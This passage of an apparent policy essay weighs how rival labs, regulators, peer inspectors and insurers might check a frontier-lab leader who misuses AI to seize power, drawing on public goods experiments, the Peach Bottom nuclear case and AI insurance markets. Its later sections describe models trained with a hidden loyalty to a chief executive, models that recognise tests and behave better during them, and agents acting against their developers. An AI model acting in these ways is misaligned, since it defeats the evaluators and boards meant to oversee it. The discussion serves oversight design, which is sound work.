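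Of the checks in the table, those between rival laboratories and between the United States and China are the most naturally mutual, because both sides face the same risks and have similar means of responding. They also have the weakest powers, since neither side can compel the other to grant access. The Commission, the FTC and the states can impose real penalties on laboratories, but they answer to others rather than to the laboratories. A laboratory can challenge a fine in court, which protects it from an unlawful decision, but it has no general authority to discipline the regulator.

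The one-way checks therefore add a step to the chain, which then continues to courts, legislatures and voters. That may be good enough where those institutions work. But it leaves the laboratories depending on the ordinary constitution, which a leader who gained enough power through AI might also be able to overcome.

A chief executive might arrange for a model that only his company uses to be trained with a hidden loyalty to him. An engineer who notices could report it to California, which can fine the company if it filed a false report. The FTC can open a case but might need months to build it. The European Commission can act against the company's products in Europe but may have no authority over the internal model. A rival laboratory can refuse to do business with the company once it learns of the problem from the press. A court could order the chief executive to stop if somebody with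 the right to sue acted quickly, but nobody in the table has a standing power to take the model away from him that day.

The checkers may also share more interests than they appear to. Governments depend on the laboratories for tax revenue, investment and some of their own operations. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the largest investment funds hold shares in nearly every large company, including those that use AI, and that investors currently favour speed. Rival laboratories compete for customers, but all of them may prefer lenient rules. If these groups have the same reason to ignore problems, adding more of them will help less than in the simple calculation with eight independent bodies.

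### Four disputed questions

Supporters can reply that this is an argument for stronger checks between equals, and many of their proposals would provide them. Their opponents doubt that such checks could work even with better laws. The two sides disagree on four questions that evidence can help to settle:

- Can equals punish one another without a superior? Opponents expect each laboratory or state to leave the job to the others, or to make a deal with the offender.
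- Can industry bodies and insurers discipline the companies that pay them? Companies that would all suffer from one member's disaster have a reason to support strict standards, but they may also protect one another.
- Can outsiders see what a laboratory's leaders do? A fisher at Alanya could see a boat in the wrong place. A hidden change to a model's training may leave no sign that an outsider would recognise, even with an embedded evaluator in the building.
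- Does escalation come in time? Graduated sanctions assume that there will be a second offence to punish more severely. A leader who successfully seizes power with AI may need only one.

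## Whether equals can punish one another without a superior

When two laboratories agree on a safety rule, either can punish the other for breaking it by ending their cooperation, without needing anyone's approval. Game theory gives a simple condition for when this threat is enough to deter a breach.

Suppose both laboratories gain something every year from keeping the agreement, such as early warning of dangerous faults. A laboratory that breaks it gains g once, by getting ahead. The other finds out and stops cooperating, which costs the offender c in every later year. People usually care less about next year's losses than about today's, and the discount factor d measures how much less. If d is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as a loss of 9 now. The later losses add up to

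cd + cd² + cd³ + ... = cd/(1 − d)

and the laboratory has no reason to cheat if this total is at least g. Rearranging gives

d ≥ g/(g + c).

With g = 10 and c = 5, d must be at least 2/3. A laboratory that expects to run out of money within a year or two may not care enough about the future to meet even that threshold. If the breach is worth 100 instead of 10, it rises to about 0.95.

The condition assumes that the other side sees the breach. If the other side has only a 50% chance of ever finding out, the expected loss halves and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. The condition also assumes that the game continues, since later losses cannot deter a breach that puts the offender beyond anyone's reach.

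The threat is also clumsy in a larger group. If one of six laboratories cheats and the other five abandon the agreement, they hurt one another as well as the cheat. They would do better to penalise only the cheat, but then somebody has to bear the burden of doing so.

### Who pays for the fine

Economists study this problem with a public goods game. Four players get 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. The group gets 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Whatever the others do, a player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up with 12 more (20 × 0.6) than if they had contributed them all.

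The players can now fine one another, and each token spent on a fine takes three from the person fined. To cancel a gain of 12 tokens, the other three players must spend 4 tokens between them.

| What happens in the round | Fourth player ends with | Each of the other three ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Only the fourth player keeps his tokens, and nobody fines him | 44 | 24 |
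| Only the fourth player keeps his tokens, and the others fine him 12 | 32 | 22.67 on average |

Each of the three would rather let the other two pay to impose the fine, which is second-order free-riding. If one of them pays the whole 4 tokens, he ends the round with 20, no better off than if nobody had contributed, while the other two keep 24 each.

In a group this small, though, the problem is less serious than it looks. If the fine persuades the fourth player to contribute in the next round, each of the others gains 8 tokens, so even someone who paid for the whole fine gets back twice what he spent. He would still prefer somebody else to pay, but he does better by paying alone than by tolerating the free-rider.

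With forty players and a return of 0.04 per token, the project is worth just as much to the group, but a reformed free-rider brings each of the others only 0.8 tokens a round. The fine would have to be 19.2 tokens. Imposing it would cost a lone punisher 6.4 tokens, which he would need eight rounds to recover.

### What players do when they can fine one another

Selfish players would never pay to fine someone in the last round, because there are no later rounds in which the fine could improve anyone's behaviour. Real people often do pay, even in games they play only once. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who developed an early version of this game in 2002, called this altruistic punishment.

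Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group kept the same four members for ten rounds without fines and ten with them. They played anonymously through computers, and nobody learned who had fined them.

In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on fining anyone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Three players each spending that much would together take about 25 tokens from the offender, twice the most a free-rider could gain. Average contributions there were 9.3 tokens without fines and 18 with them. Second-order free-riding, or leaving the punishment to others, evidently did not stop these students from fining one another.

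The results were very different in some other cities. In Athens, players contributed an average of 6.4 tokens without fines and 5.7 with them, and in Muscat fines made almost no difference. Fines detectably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities.

Where fines failed, players had often fined people who contributed as much as they did or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and they think revenge explains much of it. Across the cities as a whole, the more a player lost to fines in one round, the more he spent fining cooperative players in the next. He could not know who had fined him, but he could guess that it was probably a high contributor.

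An offender can retaliate more easily when it knows who punished it. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) cites several experiments, including Nikos Nikiforakis's 2008 study of retaliation, as evidence that fines can provoke counter-fines and lead to costly feuds. A laboratory can't publish a damaging report on a rival anonymously, so it should expect the rival to look hard for something to publish in return.

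Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students can't establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that peer punishment works best among people who are used to fair courts. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that formal law and informal sanctions support each other. A follower of Hobbes could say that the Boston students did have a sovereign, since they had grown up under one. That seems fair, although no official had to intervene in their game.

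Even fines that make people cooperate may cost more than they are worth. *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* (Fehr and Williams, 2017) reports that the cost of punishment roughly equaled the gain from cooperation in one of Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiments and considerably exceeded it in a ten-round experiment from 2008.

The result was no better when players shared a resource more like Elinor Ostrom's fishing grounds. Kingsley (2015), in *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*, had 128 students play for 15 rounds in groups of four. In half the groups, each player chose how heavily to use a shared resource, on a scale from 0 to 50. The group earned most if everyone chose 25, but self-interest pushed each player towards 40. Fines lowered the average from 33.2 to 29.5. Average earnings before the cost of punishment rose from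 $20.54 to $21.08, but punishment cost $3.83 per player, leaving $17.25. Kingsley shuffled the order in which players saw one another's choices, which made it hard to build a reputation or follow a repeat offender from round to round.

These results may each depend on the details of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* by varying 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of imposing a fine and whether players could talk. They ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. To compare them, they put each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed fully.

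Fines raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but average earnings on the scale fell from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In a second set of games, each repeated 8 to 12 times for firmer estimates, fines raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst.

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second set of games. The academics did no better than the public, and a statistical model fitted to the first set was more accurate than all 553 people. So nobody should be very confident about whether peer punishment would work among AI laboratories.

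### Agreeing on a rule before enforcing it

The best predictor of whether fines would help was whether the players could talk, which was more than three times as important to the model's accuracy as any other feature. Longer games made fines more effective only if players could talk. How much a fine took from its target, relative to what it cost the player imposing it, hardly mattered.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not fine one another. Others could fine but not talk, and a third set could talk once and then fine. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that self-government is possible without an outside enforcer. In a more complex experiment that Elinor Ostrom helped run nearly two decades later, fines did not increase the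 harvest, but talking greatly increased the players' combined earnings, and the benefit lasted after they had to stop talking.

Most of the gain in cooperation may come from talking rather than from fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) tested fines and informal agreements, separately and together, in a game where, as in Kingsley's, the best choice for the group was harder to find. Fines raised neither cooperation nor earnings, whether or not players could also make agreements. Agreements alone worked much better than fines alone.

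This contradicts Hobbes more directly than anything in the huertas, where farmers had both agreements and penalties. But an experiment by Fehr and Williams points the other way. They asked each player privately how much everyone ought to contribute, then showed the group the average answer. Earlier research had found that such a number does nothing by itself to sustain cooperation. But when players could also fine one another, groups that saw the number cooperated almost fully from the start and seldom had to punish anyone. The few players who did free-ride were almost certain to be fined.

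The two findings are compatible if conversation does more than let people know the standard. People who talk can also make promises, explain a mistake, or agree on who will punish whom. When they see only an average on a screen, they learn what the group expects, but nobody has promised anything. Published safety frameworks may be more like the average on the screen, because each laboratory writes its own without promising the others anything.

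Groups that manage through discussion alone may also fail to learn how to use fines before they need them. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, in *Learning from regulatory failure*, had 288 students manage a simulated resource in groups. Groups that began with no enforcement, or with lax enforcement, soon made voluntary agreements and did moderately well, which kept them from learning to use sanctions to do better. Other groups began with fines and no communication, which led to abuse. The researchers later prompted half of the groups to discuss whether and why to use sanctions. These groups learned from the earlier failures and worked out coordinated penalties that improved cooperation. The others tended to keep their first misconceptions, and some gave up on enforcement altogether.

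### Paying a punisher in advance

Players can fine one another, which is called peer punishment, or they can pay for a common punisher before anyone has broken a rule, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Economists call the second arrangement pool punishment. Because it costs money even when everyone follows the rules, it looks wasteful compared with peer punishment, which costs nothing in that case.

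But under peer punishment, while everyone behaves, nobody can tell which players would punish a cheat and which would leave the job to others. The willing punishers may dwindle unnoticed until someone cheats and few are left to respond. If players instead pay into a pool that funds punishment, anyone who stops paying is visible at once, and the pool can fine him too. In 2010 Karl Sigmund and his co-authors predicted from a mathematical model that players who copy whichever strategy earns most would settle on the pool if it also fined those who refused to fund it, and on peer punishment if it did not.

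Zhang and colleagues, including Sigmund, tested the prediction on 238 first-year students in Vienna, in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Each group played 50 rounds without communicating. At the start of every round, each player chose a game with no punishment, peer punishment or pool punishment, or took a small payment to sit out. Those who played could give one unit of money, which the experimenters tripled and shared among only the other players.

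In the peer version, a contributor could pay half a unit to take one unit from each free-rider. In the pool version, players paid half a unit in advance, and every offender lost one unit for each person who had paid. If everyone cooperated, a player earned 2 units a round with peer punishment and 1.5 with the pool, a quarter less, because players paid into the pool even when there was no one to punish.

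Nine groups had a pool that fined only those who gave nothing to the other players. None of these groups settled on it, and players who chose the pool version paid into the pool in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. In the other nine groups, the pool also fined anyone who had not helped to fund it. Six of them settled on the pool, and players who chose that version paid into it in 99 percent of decisions. Over the whole experiment, players contributed to the common good in 88 percent of decisions in these nine groups, compared with 49 percent in the first nine.

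Peer punishment did better than the theory predicted, and three groups under each set of rules settled on it. But a few people did most of the punishing. In the groups whose pool also fined non-funders, only 9 percent of decisions in the peer version were to punish. Those who punished earned an average of 3.78 units a round, while those who cooperated and left the punishing to others earned 4.77. If laboratories rely on one conscientious member to expose the rest, that member will probably be left worse off in the same way.

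Supporters of mutual monitoring may worry that by jointly funding a punisher, equals create their own superior, which would mean Hobbes was right about them. The Vienna experiment cannot settle this, because a computer ran the pool and fined offenders according to a fixed rule, which ruled out bribery, favoritism and fines on innocent players. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out corrupt authority, just as they left out retaliation.

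In one of the four versions of Fehr and Williams's game, the group elected a judge by majority vote, and only the judge could fine people, at the group's expense. Cooperation was high from the first round, and antisocial punishment practically disappeared. Players who could fine one another under a stated norm did about as well, after a short period with more fines. Many players chose each of these two versions throughout the 20 rounds, but almost nobody chose peer punishment without a norm, the version most earlier experiments had used.

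These judges could punish, but they were not a supreme authority, because members could move to another version of the game at the start of any round. An abusive judge would soon have lost all of the group's members. It also helped that the most cooperative players joined these groups first and elected judges like themselves.

Neither advantage transfers easily to laboratories. The laboratory with the most to hide would be the least likely to join a common inspectorate and the most likely to leave it. A player in Vienna who sat out a round gave up the benefits of the game without harming the others, but a laboratory that left would keep building models. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory, or laboratories would have to lose a great deal by leaving, and the members would need some other way to restrain the inspectors.

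A shared inspectorate for AI could answer to its members as Valencia's ditch-riders answer to the irrigators. Its job could be narrow, with one vote for each member and an outside court to hear complaints. It would become a supreme authority if it could set its own budget or extend its own powers. If one laboratory supplied most of the money, that laboratory might become the supreme authority by controlling the inspectorate.

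### From students to laboratories

In all these experiments, the experimenters acted as a superior by holding the money and deducting the fines. Players could not refuse to pay, hide their tokens or threaten the person who had fined them, except where the rules of the game allowed retaliation. In Hurwicz's terms, the experiments leave out most of the illegal moves in the true game. They show that equals will often pay to punish one another, but not that equals can enforce a punishment against someone determined to resist.

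The players also had equal resources, which laboratories do not. If the fourth player in the original game had 200 tokens instead of 20, he would gain 120 by keeping them rather than contributing them. Under the rules that Herrmann and colleagues used, each of the other three could take at most 30 tokens from him in a round, or 90 in total, so he would still come out ahead. A laboratory with far more computing power and money than its rivals might be in a similar position.

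A student who broke the rules also paid the fine himself, but when rivals penalise a laboratory, much of the loss falls on its shareholders, staff and customers. A chief executive who is secretly misusing a model gets the benefit, so g is his own gain and c is only his share of the company's loss. The penalty deters him only if it falls on him personally or gives the board a reason to remove him.

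Other differences favour the laboratories. Only a few are at the frontier, so their situation is closer to the four-player game than to the forty-player one, and a single large laboratory may have enough at stake to punish a rival without help. Laboratories know who their rivals are, which makes retaliation easier but also lets them build reputations. Above all, they can talk to one another, which most of the evidence suggests matters more than the size of the fine.

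Without a superior, though, a laboratory can do little more to a rival than publish what it knows and withdraw cooperation, as Anthropic did when it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access. The offender then loses the benefits of cooperation, which may be small between competitors who share little. Fines like those in these experiments need someone with the power to collect them. Laboratories could partly solve this problem by each leaving a large deposit with a trustee, who would keep the money if an arbitrator found a breach. But the trustee would still need a court to protect the deposit from a laboratory that wanted it back, and losing the money would hardly deter a leader who expected to gain control of a government.

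## Whether peer inspectors and insurers can discipline an industry

Two American industries have tried to police themselves after accidents that damaged the reputation of every company in the industry. The owners of nuclear power stations set up a body of inspectors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Chemical companies wrote a code of good practice after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The nuclear inspectors once helped force out the two most senior executives of a large utility, which is the nearest precedent for peers acting against an insider at the top of an organization.

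### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should also police its own, higher standards. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant, watch people work and rate the plant. In 1991 they visited about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

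INPO has no legal authority over its members, and its board consists entirely of utility executives. It relies mainly on embarrassment. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study, describes a meeting at which INPO's president shows the chief executives one another's ratings, company by company. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance is compulsory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed a safety problem.

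As Rees's title suggests, the executives care about one another's plants because a serious accident at any of them could turn the public and the government against them all. They also have a direct financial reason. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability policy will pay, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a ceiling.

Two outside bodies also back the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a plant or close it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. INPO's rating of a plant affects what its owner pays for insurance. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the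 industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them.

The inspectors' reports are secret, which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents the public from learning what the inspectors found. NRC inspectors have to read the reports, but in 1991 they could not take copies or use them as a basis for enforcement. The GAO counted about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

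### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found performance declining there and told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the station a 5, the lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986, after operators mishandled the rods that control the nuclear reaction, Pate went to Philadelphia to meet privately with Everett and the chief operating officer, John Austin.

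This account of the warnings comes from a letter Pate later wrote to the company's directors, so it shows INPO in a good light. But Austin (1988), who forwarded the letter to the NRC, did not dispute the history and accepted that management had failed to correct the problems.

The NRC had also been giving warnings. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep on duty. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a string of operator errors, after three earlier fines. The NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November 1986. INPO's rating improved from 5 to 4 that autumn.

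Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC in March 1987. The NRC confirmed that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and on 31 March it ordered the station to stay shut until the company had an approved plan for running it safely.

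Everett then asked INPO for a panel of advisers from the industry, but the company sent the NRC its recovery plan in August without properly consulting them. A committee of directors asked Pate for his opinion of the plan, which he gave on 28 August. He thought that the NRC might well accept it, but that nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters and any improvement was unlikely to last.

In September the executives told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was mainly at the plant. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave them what his spokesman called the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech. Austin later told one of the advisers that the reaction was about what he had expected. INPO's inspectors gave the station another 5 that month. In October the NRC's staff suspended its review of the plan until the company revised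 it.

In December Austin refused to let INPO read the interviews from the company's internal investigation, and relented only after Pate argued with him at length by telephone. The people interviewed had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

On 11 January 1988, Pate wrote to the chairman of the directors' committee that the staff's behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed a culture set at the highest levels of the company, and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held responsible. He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's other owners, NEIL and the NRC.

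According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988), which was opposing the company in a licensing case, the board held a special meeting on 1 February to consider INPO's report, and the company announced management changes afterwards. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, dates Austin's resignation to 3 February. On 7 March the company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and said that Everett would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting in April. Everett was to stay on the board, however, and chair its executive committee, according to Philadelphia Electric Company (1988).

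### Whose power removed the executives

INPO found the problem more than two years before the shutdown and came to see that it started at headquarters, but it could not make Everett act. It gave its lowest rating, sent several letters and made a private visit, yet he was still in office two years after the rating. NEIL did not get him to act either, although its insurance terms had entitled it to copies of INPO's reports since November 1984.

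The shutdown gave the company's directors, the only people who could replace the chief executive, a strong reason to do so. It cost $58 million in 1987 alone, according to company figures reported in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), and it would last until the NRC was satisfied.

The regulator's power therefore seems to have been decisive. Nobody can know what would have happened in 1988 without the shutdown, but 1986 is a close comparison, because INPO had by then made many of the same criticisms and the executives had ignored them. INPO still mattered because it told the directors who was responsible. Pate had expected the NRC to accept a plan that left the same people in charge. If he was right, the regulator alone might have got the plant's problems fixed but left Everett in his job.

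King and Lenox mention a case in which INPO gave its findings to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. At Peach Bottom, the information that led to the shutdown came from six outside contractors, and the NRC did not get INPO's report on the company until ten months later. If the contractors had not spoken up, INPO's secret ratings might have continued to go up and down for years.

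Pate, however, thought the engineers' presence had probably made the operators behave worse. He also criticised the company's plan because it added so many independent monitors and committees that managers would no longer feel responsible for their own staff. This is a fair objection to adding many checks inside a company, but the engineers were such a check, and the only one that worked.

For frontier laboratories, the precedent is encouraging about boards but rather discouraging about peers. Everett was complacent, but nothing suggests that he was plotting anything. He let the inspectors in year after year, which an executive with a secret to protect would try to avoid. His directors were willing to listen to outsiders, and the NRC could keep the reactors shut for as long as it liked, but no regulator has yet shown that it can keep a laboratory's leaders away from a model they use only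 internally.

### A code without penalties

The chemical companies had no such regulator behind their code. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent ten years earlier, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

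The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could choose its own target. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the time King and Lenox wrote it had never done so. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, since it restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another, and laboratories would face the same restriction.

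King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities because they were large.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit for its size and line of business, and counted it as dirty if it emitted more. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with other pesticide factories instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

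Members were dirtier than non-members in the same line of business when the programme began, and they then cleaned up more slowly. The difference in their rates of improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They found no evidence that it did any good. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not.

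There are reasons for doubt. The statistical models explained only a small part of why some companies improved and others did not. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. The code also covered more than emissions. In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that membership cut the rate of accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds, but a separate study of theirs found that it increased toxic air pollution. A company has more reason to spend money on preventing accidents than on stopping slow solvent leaks, because accidents wreck its own plant and get on the news.

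King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting a shared reputation, and that a trade association can do this by changing public opinion without changing its members' behaviour. Membership could even help a poor performer by making it look like everybody else. They conclude that a code probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The industry moved some way in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

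The safety frameworks that laboratories write for themselves have much in common with the original Responsible Care. A laboratory could publish one in good faith and still fall behind on its promises.

### How insurers change what companies do

An insurer is an outsider with its own money at stake. It can inspect a business before covering it, charge more for bad practice, refuse to pay for certain losses, or withdraw. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has done this since 1866, when boilers often exploded. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company would insure it.

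Insurers can discipline even the police. The law professor John Rappaport showed in 2017 that insurers of small American cities press police departments to change their training and their rules on the use of force. In 2010 the insurance pool that covered Maywood, near Los Angeles, ended the city's coverage, largely because of claims against its police. The pool had no authority over the officers, but the city could not afford to go without insurance, so it disbanded the force. Such pressure has little effect on large cities, which can afford to go without insurance and usually pay their own claims.

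Large companies can also avoid insurers' scrutiny by carrying their own risk. BP carried most of its own risk in the Gulf of Mexico, so no outside insurer had much reason to question how it drilled the well that blew out in 2010, killing eleven people. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official inquiry's report, called the company's safety lapses chronic and found that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight. The inquiry had considered a body modelled on INPO that might have sent its evaluations to insurers as well as regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

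Insurers also need to know roughly how often losses happen and how large they are. Boilers blew up often enough for engineers to learn which ones were dangerous. With very rare disasters, an insurer is mostly guessing, and it may exclude them from coverage rather than pay for experts who would improve the guess.

Having money at stake does not always lead insurers to monitor their customers. The branch of insurance closest to the problem of the apex insider is directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits over how company leaders run the business. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that trade for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that the insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their customers were run.

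### The market for AI insurance

So far, established insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. A broker at Aon told the paper that insurers could cope with a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not with thousands of losses caused at once by one developer's mistake.

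Other firms sell insurance for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that underperform. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that covers losses from mistakes by chatbots and similar tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and combines audits against it with insurance, much as the boiler company combined inspection with cover.

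These products cover businesses whose AI tools give customers the wrong price or leak private data. Such losses happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and insurers can test the tools. None is known to give an insurer the right to inspect how a frontier laboratory trains its models, let alone how its chief executive uses them.

The laboratories themselves are hard to insure. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the paper's sources thought the figure was much lower. The laboratories already faced far larger claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies were considering insuring themselves, as BP and the large cities do, by setting aside investors' money to pay future claims.

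A low coverage limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $300 million. The insurer would pay an average of $300,000 a year for that risk. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the public an average of $250 million a year, but it would justify a premium discount of only $150,000, which is too little to justify hiring a team of AI experts to check which laboratories qualified.

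Governments could change this by requiring laboratories to carry much more insurance. They could also copy the nuclear rule and make every laboratory contribute when one of them causes a disaster. The laboratories would then have a financial reason to inspect one another, and an insurer they jointly owned could insist on seeing the results, as NEIL did. But the nuclear law also caps the total that nuclear companies pay, so they still have too little reason to guard against the worst accidents.

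### Whether an insurer would notice a seizure of power

Suppose a chief executive uses his laboratory's models to take control of a government. Standard liability policies have long excluded losses from war, rebellion and "usurped power", and they commonly exclude harm the customer intended. An insurer could write a policy without these exclusions, but somebody would still have to bring a claim. A court would then have to enforce it, and the chief executive might control the courts if he had succeeded.

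The insurer would therefore lose almost no money from a seizure of power, though its staff might lose a lot as citizens. Its figures would not reveal preparations for one either. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive may work well for every customer and lead to no claims until he uses that loyalty.

Insurers might still help unintentionally. A company that insured a laboratory against theft of its models would want to know who could copy them, whether two people had to approve each change, and whether anyone could switch off the logs. Those precautions would also hinder a chief executive if they applied to him and the insurer reported its findings to the board as well as to management. Lenders who finance a laboratory's data centres could make such cover a condition of their loans. The insurer would still depend on the board, a court or a regulator to stop the chief executive, as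 INPO did.

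## Whether outsiders can see what a laboratory's leaders do

Unlike a fisher who cheats at Alanya, a chief executive who misuses a frontier model does it out of sight, on computers his own company controls. Even a board or regulator with the power to punish him may never learn of the misuse.

Outsiders can test a laboratory's models to learn what they can do, such as whether they could help somebody make a weapon. They can also review its safeguards to learn whether the company would notice a model misbehaving or an employee stealing one. But to find an apex insider, they would have to examine how the leaders use models inside the company and what changes those leaders order to the training. Evaluators have done a great deal of work on models and have recently started on safeguards, but they seem to have published nothing on how leaders use models.

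### What evaluators examine now

Evaluators usually put questions or scenarios to a model and study its answers, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. They often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. A model that secretly served the chief executive would probably pass most such tests anyway, because it could answer ordinary questions normally.

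Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has had more access inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work might act against their developers' wishes. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

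This research looks for AI systems that disobey the company. But an apex insider's model would obey the head of the company, and evaluators learn what the company wants largely from people who work for him.

To check the leaders, an evaluator would need records of who used each unreleased model and for what, how many copies exist, and who approved each change to the training. The records would have to cover the chief executive as well as the engineers, and be impossible for him to edit. Like the fishers at Port Lameron, a laboratory could choose a rule that is easy to monitor, such as forbidding everyone, including the chief executive, to use an unreleased model outside a logged system. An evaluator would then have to check that the logs were complete, which is probably easier than searching a model for a hidden loyalty. Somebody could still run a copy elsewhere, but a frontier model needs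 a lot of computing power, so a gap in the company's computing records might reveal it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". By December the two companies had carried out the promise quite differently.

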